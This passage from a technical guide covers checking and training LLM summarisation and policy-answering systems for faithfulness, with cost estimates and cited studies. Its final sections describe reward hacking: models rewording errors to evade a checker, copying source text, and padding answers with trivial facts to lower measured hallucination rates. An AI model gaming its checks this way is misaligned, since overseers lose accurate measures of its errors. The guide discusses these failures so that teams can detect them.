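Some meetings, such as disciplinary hearings and board meetings, need more care because they can have legal consequences and people who were absent may rely on the record years later. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes a tool that records and summarises conversations for adult social care, where an error could affect the support someone receives. The tool uses a hosted OpenAI model, and the vendors do not train on the council's data. Organisations can therefore process some sensitive material without running a model on their own computers, if their rules and contracts allow an outside provider.

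### A support assistant that answers from company policy

A customer who asks about refunds may act on the answer before anyone at the company reads it. The most likely serious error is an invented answer to a question the policy does not cover, so the test set should include many such questions. A quick way to produce them is to take an answerable question and delete the policy clause that answers it.

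Suppose the assistant answers a million questions a year, each from 5,000 tokens of policy, and 3% of its answers are unsupported. Haiku 5.5 checks each whole answer in a single call and writes 200 tokens. As before, the checker catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. Staff handle every flagged answer, at an assumed cost of $5 each.

| Item | Number a year | Cost |
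|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,000,000 | about $600 |
| Bad answers sent to staff | 24,000 | $120,000 |
| Good answers sent to staff | 97,000 | $485,000 |
| Bad answers that reach customers | 6,000 | depends on the promise made |

The checks cost far less than the false alarms. If Sonnet 5.5 halved the false alarms, it would save about $242,000 a year in staff time, and the checks would cost about $12,000. The company should therefore choose its checker and cut-off by testing them on labelled answers, not by the price per token.

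It could also replace a flagged answer with the exact text of the relevant policy clause and offer a handover to staff if the clause does not help. Many customers whose answers were wrongly flagged would then get what they need without a handover. The quoted clause cannot contain an invented promise, although the search system may still have retrieved the wrong clause.

At this volume, training might be worthwhile, especially if the assistant keeps answering questions that the policy does not cover. The training questions should then include unanswerable ones, which CANOE's training set lacked. The company should also keep the policy in the prompt instead of training the model to remember it, because a model that had memorised the refund period might still give the old one after the policy changes.

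### Discharge summaries from a small model inside a hospital

If a hospital does not allow patient records to leave its own computers, it has fewer models to choose from and more reason to train one, but it should still begin by comparing several small models. A hospital that started with Gemma 3 4B, which improved little with DPO, might reasonably decide not to train at all.

If it does train, it should clean its doctors' past summaries before using them as targets, because they often contain facts from outside the record. Revisions made with a detector are a cheaper source of preference pairs than hand-cleaned examples. Without the $7,200 for labels, the extra fixed cost in the earlier calculation would fall to about $8,600.

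Another option is reinforcement learning, which *ASCRIBE* (2026) used to train small models to write clinical notes in Thai. It chose small models because they can run on a hospital's premises. It first used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Reinforcement learning then rewarded notes for making statements the transcript supported and for keeping the clinically important facts. Both rewards are needed because a model could satisfy the first alone by writing very little and the second alone by including everything.

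Jhaveri, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, had earlier used similar rewards for grounding and completeness. An automatic evaluator compared the claims in each note with the conversation, so the method didn't need a separate reward model or human-written notes. This removes most of the labelling work from training, though clinicians still have to label the final test.

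A doctor would still review every summary before signing it. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and each review takes five minutes, the doctors' time costs about $167,000. A rented L40S would add $14,000, or 70 cents per summary. If training shortened each review by one minute, the time saved would cover the $8,600 training cost after about 5,200 summaries, or roughly three months. But a careful doctor has to compare every claim with the record even when the summary has no errors, so the hospital should time some reviews before counting on this saving.

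### Combining the routes

Most systems use more than one route. *AgenticSum* (2026) divides clinical summarisation among components that shorten the record, write a draft, look for unsupported statements and repair them. Another component determines whether the summary needs a further round. This division lets the model change only the unsupported statements, rather than rewrite the whole summary and perhaps add new errors.

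A checker's output can also become training data, as in the hospital study. A team can therefore start with a checker and save every draft and correction. If volume later justifies training, the team will already have much of the data. Corrections by human reviewers will be more valuable than automatic ones.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) shows how much each part of a combined system can contribute. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct or retract its own false statements, with rewards drawn from signals inside the model. The full system, which chose the best of 32 candidate corrections, produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors, 13 from corrections that fixed an error, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which affected what followed.

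Most of the benefit therefore came from corrections during writing rather than from the model making fewer mistakes unaided. The effects of the parts were also not additive, since the reduction without corrections in the running text was 31%, more than the 23 points that the other two parts contributed in the full system. The study measured factual errors, so the proportions may differ for faithfulness to a document, but a team that combines routes should test the whole system as well as each part.

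### Using different checkers for training and testing

A checker that supplies the training rewards or preference pairs should not also serve as the final test. Suppose a model's summaries contain 100 errors, of which the checker can detect 80. Training removes 60 of those 80 but none of the other 20. The checker's count falls by 75%, from 80 to 20, while the true number falls by 60%, from 100 to 40. The checker now detects only half of the remaining errors, down from 80%, so it is a weaker safeguard for the trained model than for the original.

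Training can have a worse result. If the model learns to reword 60 of its errors so that they pass the checker, the number it flags again falls by 75%, but all 100 errors remain.

Several studies have found versions of this problem. Si and colleagues trained one model only on short answers and left out its MiniCheck score because the model copied pieces of the source, and copied text usually passes a test of support. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several rewards for writing short descriptions of users from several sources. One version of the model learned to exploit its reward, and a separate judge, OpenAI's o1, rated its text as less accurate and more repetitive.

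Rewarding a low error rate can also encourage padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, points out that a model can lower its hallucination rate by adding true statements of little value. An answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 10 has a rate of 20%. Adding ten trivial facts halves the rate to 10% without removing either error. The model's developers therefore gave more weight to the claims that matter most to the answer, and adjusted the penalty according to how well the answer did its main task. A final test that counts serious errors per summary would expose such padding, because the added facts would not change the count.

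Training a model on the metric used to test it does not always lead the model to game that metric. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), a competition entry, used the competition's measure of matching medical concepts as its reward. A separate judge found no sign of gaming, which the competition's measure alone could not have shown.

People should judge the final results, or at least a different kind of checker from the one used in training. Seethakantha and colleagues, for example, used detectors to create the training pairs and clinicians to count the errors. The test documents should also be new, so a team that trains the model on one set and uses another to choose the prompt and the checker's cut-off needs a third set for the final result.

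The same caution applies even without training. A system that writes 64 drafts and returns the highest-scoring one will tend to select drafts that the checker overrates, and writing more drafts gives it more chances to find one. A team that revises its prompt until the checker stops flagging problems makes a similar selection by hand.
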